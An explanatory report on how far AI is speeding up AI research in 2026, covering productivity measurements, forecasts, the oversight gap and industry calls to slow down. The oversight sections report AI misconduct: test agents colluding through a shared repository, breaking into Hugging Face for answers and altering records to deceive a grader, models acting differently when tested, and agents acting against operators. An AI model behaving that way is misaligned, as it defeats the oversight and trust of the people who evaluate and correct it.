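In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term broadly and did not mean research without people, but the remark is still hard to reconcile with the October report. AI's contribution may have grown since then, or it may have been important all along without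 changing the pace, for example by making up for ideas getting harder to find. An interview is also much weaker evidence than a series of measurements.

Epoch AI's public index is a partial check on Anthropic's internal one. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the public index in November, above the level predicted by the trend before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This score is consistent with a recent acceleration, but it could also reflect one unusually successful model. The public index also excludes models that companies use only internally, and those models raised METR's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

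OpenAI has suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. A base model has learned to predict text but has not gone through later training, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts. Perplexity avoids the problem that models eventually master benchmarks. But it leaves out reinforcement learning and other later training, which have produced many recent gains, so research could speed up substantially without a matching change in perplexity.

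Revenue is a broader sign of progress, since customers pay for abilities they find useful. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, the total grows faster, even if neither company's growth rate changes.

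Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A chart of the whole industry would show accelerating growth, even though neither company's growth rate rose. The same problem can affect a chart of the industry's best model, because the lead may pass from a company that improves slowly to one that improves faster.

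Public records of discoveries depend less on any company's own data. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined such records for cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* They found that discoveries had increased sharply in cybersecurity and somewhat in mathematics, but they found no clear acceleration in optimisations, such as faster versions of known algorithms.

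Optimisations are the closest of the three to AI research, so that result is evidence against a large general speed-up. How strong the evidence is depends on how much of the best work becomes public. An AI company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, and outsiders who compete to improve public algorithms have far less computing power. The increase in security flaws found is easier to observe because people report them so that others can fix them. Some of the increase may have come from AI making it cheap enough to search old software that nobody had examined closely, and a simple count gives minor flaws the same weight as serious ones.

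The finding on mathematics is already out of date, because an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following month. AI's contribution to a field can change that quickly, but the result doesn't show that AI research changed as quickly, since AI research depends on training runs, which a proof doesn't need.

### Why gains in productivity are hard to measure

Measuring whether AI has made researchers more productive has proved difficult. The best-known attempt is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed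 it had cut it by 20%.

The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. METR (2026) published newer data in February suggesting that AI had become more helpful to developers. By then the experiment was harder to run, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A trial will underestimate AI's benefit if the people who gain most from it refuse to take part or withhold the tasks it helps with most.

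The gap between what the developers felt and what the clock showed is still relevant, because most later figures are self-reports.

| Who reported or took part | When | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced open-source developers, measured in a randomised trial | Early 2025 | 19% more time per task |
| Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic | Late 2025 | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
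| Technical workers in METR's survey | February–April 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4 times |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos 5 | A few months before October 2026 | About 6 times |
| Anthropic staff using the newest internal model | October 2026 | About 12 times |

The rows don't form a single trend, because the groups and questions differ. METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, relayed by the LessWrong user wunan, come from heavy users of the model. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which employees voted with emoji. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse answer options and the framing of its questions.

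Wishful thinking alone probably can't explain the highest figures. Developers in the 2025 trial thought they had taken 80% of their normal time but had actually taken 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated by the same factor, a reported twelvefold gain in productivity would really be eightfold, still far above the twofold increase in the company's progress. The exaggeration may be greater now, but much of the gap must come from the difference between personal productivity and a company's progress.

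Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold gain would literally mean. Anthropic would be as happy with its present situation as with having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Such a gain is very unlikely, according to the article. An employee who answers "four times" may be thinking mainly of coding, or of how long today's output would have taken to produce by hand.

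That last comparison exaggerates the benefit because people choose different work when it takes less time. Suppose a researcher used to run one valuable experiment a week. With AI, the researcher runs that one and eleven others, each worth a tenth as much, that nobody had thought worth a day or two of coding. Doing all twelve without AI would have taken twelve weeks, so the researcher could truthfully report being twelve times as productive. But the week's work is only 2.1 times as valuable as before.

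Records of what people do with AI have a similar weakness. Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to see whether they could be used to estimate how much time AI saved. She treated the result as an upper limit on the productivity gain. People tend to give an agent tasks it is good at, and you can't tell from a transcript whether they would have done those tasks without the agent.

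Kwa starts from the eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's staff merge, rather than from self-reports. Coding is only part of research, so he asks how much total output must have risen for people to produce that much more code. A simple version of the reasoning assumes that coding and other work matter equally and that output is proportional to the square root of their product. If coding rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa tried several economic models, and in all of them the gain from coding agents was more than a factor of 2.

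The result depends on his assumption that a line of AI-written code is as useful and concise as a line written before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the simple calculation gives a gain of 2. If it takes four times as many, the gain is 1.4. Measuring how much working software the code provides would therefore improve the estimate more than counting the lines more accurately.

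How much such gains speed up the whole company depends on labour's weight in research. If everything else stays the same, a twelvefold gain in labour doubles the pace of research when labour's weight is about 28% (12^0.28 ≈ 2), and a fourfold gain doubles it when the weight is 50%. Both the highest self-reports and claims a third as large are therefore compatible with METR's estimate.

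## What forecasters expect and how they have done

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled surprised many people who forecast AI progress, and some now expect automated AI research as early as 2027. Their new dates deserve more weight if earlier forecasts predicted 2026 well.

### A forecast from before the acceleration

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight participants had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and the other ten were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events of all kinds. Both groups estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

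METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with better software. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if it grew tenfold a year in those six years, or a millionfold in total, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year. More chips could contribute, but both groups thought the supply of chips was unlikely to accelerate much.

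The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Supposing that AI succeeded at day-long tasks made little difference to either group, since many participants already expected this by 2027.

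Public tests such as the shadow evaluations suggest that AI has not yet mastered month-long projects. METR's figure for Anthropic doesn't settle the original question either, because it is closer to two than to three and covers only one company. A two-year period must start by January 2027 to count.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when the forecasters assumed a tenfold acceleration, partly because the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. METR calls the results only suggestive, because there were just eighteen participants and their answers to several questions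 differed by orders of magnitude.

### Forecasts made in 2026

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a forecasting model with eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its central assumption is

f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)^v

where f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly better models lead to more automation. Suppose AI could already do half of the tasks in January 2026, the top of Kwa's range. To reach 99%, the left side must rise from 1 to 99. If 1/v is 3, that takes 99³, or about a million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, or 13-fold together. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes a little over five years. If 1/v is 1.5, a thousandfold increase is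 enough, and it takes less than three.

Kwa's simulations also allow for automation speeding up software research and for slower growth in computing power after 2029. In the median simulation, AI can do more than 99% of the tasks in 2032. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes the inputs as educated guesses. Even so, he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

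In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He wrote in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had also come to expect much more from AI on very large software tasks that are easy to check.

In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability of at least 60% that a leading model will be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028. He put the chance for 2027 at only 30%, because he thought research still needed some creativity that AI had not shown. He expects someone to demonstrate the process with a smaller, cheaper model first. If no leading model can do it by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that people must fix.

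In August, the AI Futures Project tried three ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive: extending the trend in time horizons, in AI companies' revenue, and in coding uplift. For the third and simplest, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold uplift would correspond to an automated coder. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the estimate is spring 2028. Starting from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April would bring the date forward to autumn 2027.

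All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The full model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but his co-author Brendan Halstead lowered this to 60% to allow for problems the model leaves out.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again in November because of METR's report on Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi writes that he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and that the project puts it above 50%.

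In the same month, Ajeya Cotra estimated that AI had already made research work at Anthropic about ten times as fast, according to *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026). This much-quoted estimate and the twelvefold gain that the company's staff report are both compatible with METR's twofold figure, because research labour is only one of the inputs to AI progress.

### How earlier predictions turned out

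Zvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate of AI's contribution is well above that range. But if the overall speed-up was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's forecast.

Cotra also underestimated progress at first. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 448* that by early March she felt the software forecasts she had made on 14 January were much too conservative, and thought it reasonable to expect AI to complete tasks of about 100 hours by the end of the year. In late November the horizon was about one working week, or roughly 40 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 100 hours about five months later. Her revised forecast would then be about four months too early, which is a small error by the standards of AI forecasting. METR had also changed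 its set of tasks in the meantime.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made more detailed predictions. Its scenario had AI reaching human level in mid-2027 and superintelligence in early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. These dates were earlier than lead author Kokotajlo's own median, which was already 2028 at publication.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well. So did its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind, as one analysis put the gap at seven months. But China did not merge its leading AI projects, and a survey did not show the predicted rise in how much the public thinks about AI. The group graded its own predictions, and the 70–90%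 figure depends on which ones it counts and how it averages them.

Others use different measures and reach different verdicts. Naam finds progress far slower than *AI 2027* projected, judging by the real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI. Zvi bases his verdict on METR's twofold speed-up and considers progress several months ahead of the scenario.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved much more than 10–30%. In December 2025 it released a model that put fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. By April, in the project's next update, Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder was mid-2028, and by November he expected the intelligence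 explosion in 2027.

Opinion outside the group changed just as abruptly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin recalls that Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later, new coding agents had changed his mind. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising fairly steadily since September 2024. Forecasters seem to have reacted more to how useful the latest models felt than to the measured trend.

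AI companies have also set target dates for themselves. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and announced that month that it had one. The system still often needed help with tasks that would take a person more than half a day. That would be acceptable for a human intern, but the system is still some way from being a researcher who needs no supervision.

Anthropic made a far more ambitious prediction. In March 2025, it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics. But none of the models Epoch AI tested in November met the standard it sets for its employees on any task, so powerful AI will probably arrive later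 than Anthropic predicted unless an unreleased model is far better.

In these few cases, forecasters tended to underestimate progress on work that a program can check and overestimate progress on other work. If that continues, AI will take over the engineering side of AI research sooner than cautious forecasters expect, but it will take over choosing research questions later than enthusiastic forecasters expect.

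### Why the forecasts are hard to compare

Forecasts that seem to disagree often concern different events. Several of them allow people to keep doing part of the research.

| Forecast | Chance or date | Would AI still need people for some of the research? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot study, August 2025: AI progress becomes three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Possibly |
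| Kwa, at METR, February 2026: AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 | Yes, for the last 1% |
| Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, spring 2026: full automation by the end of 2028 | Just under 30% | No |
| Clark, spring 2026: a leading model can train its successor by itself by the end of 2028 | At least 60% | No |
| Halstead, at the AI Futures Project, August 2026: a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders, by January 2030 | 60% | Yes, possibly for most decisions |

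Clark's probability is twice Greenblatt's, but the event he is forecasting may be easier to achieve. A model could train a successor, but not as well or as cheaply as a company's researchers could, and some people would not call that full automation. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its forecast would not be wrong if the date passed because a government had slowed AI down.

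The size of a speed-up also depends on the period it is compared with. According to Wiblin, scores on the Epoch index have risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as they did from 2022 to 2024. The change coincided with the first models that reason step by step before answering. If progress in Anthropic's models sped up 2.5 times at the same point, METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 would include six months at the old pace and thirteen at the faster one, averaging about twice the old pace. Doubling that average would make progress about four times as fast as in 2022–2024. METR's pilot study uses a different baseline, 2018 to 2024. Wiblin notes that other analyses of the Epoch data show a smaller jump in 2024.

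The forecasts are not fully independent, because they share some of the same people and evidence. When Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift in August, he used Anthropic's staff survey, a METR study and a private estimate by Greenblatt. He based the doubling time partly on the opinions of Greenblatt and his co-author Eli Lifland. The same three people set the inputs for all three of the project's methods, so similar results are weaker confirmation than they would be from three separate teams. The November forecasts all rely on METR's report, from which Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. If METR overestimated the acceleration, many of those forecasts would be wrong too. Mother Jones describes the forecasters most worried about AI as a small world in which, for example, Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member whose warnings drew wide attention that month.

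Some forecasters also have an interest in the answer. Clark's company benefits if investors believe its models will soon build their successors, although he says he reached his view reluctantly and mainly from public information. Linch argues for a government-led slowdown, which short timelines make more urgent. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but they matter more when the forecaster also judges whether the prediction came true.

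That problem will return with OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it an internal goal that OpenAI might miss, and OpenAI now reports "strong progress" towards it, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI says the system will be able to make further progress on deep learning and alignment. Agents that find small improvements to training programs arguably do that already, so outsiders will need a stricter test, agreed in advance, to tell whether OpenAI has succeeded.

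## Whether people can oversee research done by AI

An automated researcher would do much of the work on its own successor, so any mistakes it made could end up in the next model. As AI does more of this work, each generation shapes the next one more, according to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Faster progress could also leave too little time to measure what a model can do, assess the risks and test the safeguards.

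Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and spends six weeks testing it. If research becomes four times as fast and testing doesn't, the next model will be ready about when testing ends. If the model began doing research on its first day, a fault that testers find in the sixth week could already have affected most of the work on its successor.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. With more expert staff or better tools, a company could close the gap, but it might still skip reviews to save time or money.

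Automation could increase the need for oversight. AI systems doing research produce more code, experiments and decisions each day than people do. They might also make more mistakes, because they lack some skill, someone has tampered with their training data, or they have learned to get a good score without doing the task properly. If progress is faster, each decision also has larger consequences. For example, approving one training run could bring a much bigger jump in capability than it does today.

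At the same time, people could become less able to oversee the research. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to check the work, and those who no longer write code gradually lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors in it. AI might also produce results that people find hard to follow, such as methods based on unfamiliar mathematics. Toner and colleagues add that competition pushes companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. If very few researchers remained, a handful of people could decide, with little to restrain them, to build dangerous capabilities.

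But automation could also narrow the gap. Researchers who spend less time on routine coding could spend more on oversight. AI systems leave far more detailed records of their work than people do, and a company can watch them continuously, which employees would not accept. AI could also become more reliable than people, which would reduce the need for oversight.

Chan and colleagues compare this with the move from machine-level instructions to modern programming languages. Programmers gave up direct control of each instruction but could write more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the programs that translate modern languages into machine instructions follow fixed rules and rarely contain bugs, whereas an AI doing research has to interpret what people want.

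### Eight times the output, the same review hours

Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* also reports the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. This rise gives reviewers more to read, even if some of the code is unnecessary.

A hypothetical team makes 100 changes to its code each week, and its reviewers have 50 hours to check them, or half an hour per change. Five of the changes contain a serious fault, and the reviewers catch four. AI then raises the number of changes to 800 a week, with the same proportion of faults, so 40 contain a serious fault. Dividing the 50 hours equally would leave less than four minutes per change. The table shows what happens if the reviewers instead keep spending half an hour on each change they review.

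| Who checks the changes | Serious faults that get through each week |
|---|---|
| Before AI: people check all 100 | 1 |
| People check 100 of the 800, chosen at random | 36 |
| An AI reviewer checks all 800 and catches 90% of the faults; people then check 100 at random | 3.6 |
| The AI reviewer does the same, and people check the 100 changes it is least sure about, which include every fault it missed | 0.8 |
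| The AI reviewer again chooses what people check, but it can't recognise a quarter of the faults at all | 9.6 |

Without an AI reviewer, faults would have to become 36 times rarer for only one a week to get through. A good AI reviewer solves most of the problem, and one that also reliably sends the changes it might have misjudged to people solves all of it. But if the AI that writes the code and the AI that reviews it are similar models, they may miss the same faults. The reviewer then won't send those changes to people, who will find the faults only by luck.

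The AI Security Institute raised the same concern in a letter to the British prime minister in November. Inc. Russia reports that the institute expects companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check. Errors those systems miss could then affect later models.

OpenAI may be close to that point. Each of its researchers now directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. A researcher who spent all day checking this work would have about 80 minutes for each eight hours of it. That may be enough when a program can score the result, but not when someone has to work out whether an experiment tested the right thing.

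### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects. Four of them would show fairly directly whether people are keeping up.

| Measure | What the company would record | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Faults by level of review | How closely people checked a random sample of AI's work, which faults they found, and when | Whether AI's work needs more checking than before |
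| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, on directing AI and on reviewing what it produces | Whether review grows along with AI's output |
| AI's part in major decisions | Staff answers to a short survey whenever the company approves a large training run or a release | Whether AI influences the decisions where mistakes would cost most |
| Permissions | The actions AI may take without approval, such as changing live code or starting a training run | How much depends on AI being right when nobody checks |

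None of these is reliable alone. Existing checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI ones, so a low fault rate can mean that AI's work is good or that its faults go unnoticed. Recorded review time doesn't show whether the reviewer read the work carefully. To protect their reputations, researchers might play down AI's part in a decision. A rule that requires human approval achieves little if people approve everything.

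The measures are more useful together. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in major decisions while faults in its work became more common. In the invented team, output rose eightfold but the fault rate stayed the same, so the fault rate alone would have shown no change. Recording review time as well would have shown that people were checking only an eighth of the work.

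Companies could compile permission lists fairly easily, since they already have to decide what their agents may do. Tracking faults would take the most effort, partly because people and AI often write different parts of the same program and a flaw in a research paper may go unnoticed for years. Companies could share the most sensitive figures with governments in confidence. But even good measures mostly record automation that has already happened. Companies that fear regulation might also understate how much they have automated unless outsiders can check their figures.

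### What one model can pass to the next

When a company trains a new model from scratch, the previous model can influence the new one only through its work, such as writing code, producing data or judging experiments. Toner and colleagues describe how companies already use language models on a massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions and help with safety training. If a grading model tended to mark wrong answers correct when they sounded confident, the next model would learn to sound confident. If that model then graded answers for its own successor, the bias could persist or grow without anyone intending it.

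More frequent model generations also give people more chances to miss a serious flaw. If testing misses such a flaw in one generation out of twenty, the chance of missing at least one is about 10% over two generations and 40% over ten. But a missed flaw may not last, because a later, more capable model might help people find it.

Several participants in the workshop described by Toner and colleagues worried about unwanted goals as well as errors. An AI system might acquire a goal by accident during training, or someone might plant one deliberately. With little human oversight, the system could then use its research on future models to pursue that goal. Toner and colleagues call this concern more speculative. It requires a model to have a lasting goal and to pass it on to its successor despite the successor's training and tests, whereas an ordinary error only has to go unnoticed.

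Agents sometimes act against their operators' wishes. In 2026, during tests at several organisations, including the AI Security Institute, agents took actions that nobody had intended. The institute describes its case in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Outsiders could also exploit companies' trust in their agents. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that research agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build, so the damage could outlast the agent.

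A company faces similar risks from its employees, but people differ from one another and usually work on a few projects each. Thousands of copies of one model may work on many projects at once, and all of them could have the same weakness. Limiting what each copy can access would reduce the risk but slow the work, since an agent that has to wait for permission can't work through the night.

### The AI Security Institute's warning

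In its letter of 29 November to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, the AI Security Institute (2026) reached the central conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

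The oversight techniques may still work, despite the lack of evidence that they will. The institute drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers, according to Inc. Russia, but many of the figures are the companies' own estimates. The institute accepts that shortages of chips or data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. That would give people more time to improve their oversight methods.

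Governments might not know how much time they have, because companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. In October, the AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were appearing earlier, while models were still in development. Tests just before a public release would come too late for those risks.

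The institute wants developers to adopt common practices for monitoring their most advanced models, being open about how far they have automated research, and managing the risks. It plans to publish draft standards for all three within weeks, but they will be voluntary. Each developer currently decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether it keeps to its own limits. Companies acknowledge that they lack clear ways to keep more capable models under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), and several of their leaders joined a call in September to slow AI's progress.

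### What experts disagree about

How hard oversight becomes depends partly on how much of the research people still do. The experts at the July 2025 workshop, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) organised, had very different pictures of this. Toner and colleagues distinguish four:

- AI takes over more and more tasks, research becomes ten and then a hundred times as productive, and people's involvement and understanding fall towards zero.
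- AI takes over more and more tasks, but the results aren't good enough to drive further improvement, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- AI speeds up some tasks but can't do others, such as devising a whole research programme. Progress stays manageable, with people closely involved.
- Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

If capabilities level off, people will have time to catch up with what AI has built. If progress keeps creating new work for people, they will remain in a position to notice problems but could be too busy to look for them, so keeping people in the research is not enough to ensure oversight.

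Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will lead the two main camps to agree, because each can explain away evidence for the other's view. At the time of the workshop, for example, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. Likewise, a rise in the share of automated tasks could mean that AI will soon do the rest, or that it has only done the easy ones.

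The participants also disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was and how it ranked among the risks of AI, but they broadly agreed that one was possible and that people should start preparing. One reason to prepare was that research inside a company could accelerate enormously with few visible signs until the resulting systems affected the outside world. Better measures of oversight would be useful either way, because even slow automation can leave important work unchecked.

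### Whether safety research can keep pace

AI creates more work for people to check, but it can also help them make AI safe. It can review code, test models in far more situations than people could, and do safety research, as in Anthropic's project on weaker models supervising stronger ones. If safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research, the oversight gap doesn't have to widen.

People's ability to oversee AI research depends heavily on how well they can measure safety. AI does its best research when it has a clear score to raise, such as a program's speed or a benchmark result. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so they can look safer in tests than they are.

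Amdahl's law gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose AI makes the parts of research with a clear score ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If those parts take up 90% of the time in capability research but only half in safety research, capability research becomes 5.3 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast. A safety project that used to take as long as developing one new model would then take as long as developing almost three. Better ways to measure safety could do more to close that gap than extra AI researchers, who would mostly speed up the half that is already fast.

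Companies also choose how to divide their chips and staff. Chan and colleagues note that researchers might spend the time AI saves them on improving capabilities, which would increase the need for oversight. They suggest that companies compare how much AI helps their safety teams with how much it helps other teams, and track its performance on both kinds of research. A staff survey could give a first answer cheaply, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

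The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. If AI becomes good at predicting how criminals might misuse biology before it becomes good at helping them do so, automation will improve people's defences. In cybersecurity, the defensive and offensive abilities arrive together, because a system that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. The outcome then depends on whether defenders can repair the flaws before the ability spreads, and the organisations responsible may not work faster just because AI research does.

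Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress on safety could lead companies to take more risks if they believed that safety research was keeping up.

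## Whether companies and governments will slow the process

If safety research can't keep up with capability research, companies could slow capability research down. Forecasts such as Kwa's and the AI Futures Project's leave out this possibility. Since September 2026, several heads of the leading companies have said publicly that capability research should go slower.

### The September call to slow down

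In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under his proposal, companies would still train new models, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in July that alarmed him, which The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit flaws in software. The agents in the test began communicating through a shared software repository and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the test's answers. They then altered the records of what they had done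 to try to deceive the automatic grader. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could hijack computers across the internet.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
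2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The second is legally awkward, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. As Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, explains, Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits. For the third step he proposed four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

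He also set the condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports to prevent this, including limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model.

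Within two days, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division had backed Dario Amodei. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and said companies could start without waiting for a waiver or a new law. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

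President Trump rejected a slowdown because, he argued, whoever wins at AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a conference that companies should "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang has an obvious interest in speed because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies compete to buy. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

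Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on more powerful AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

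### What the companies have done since

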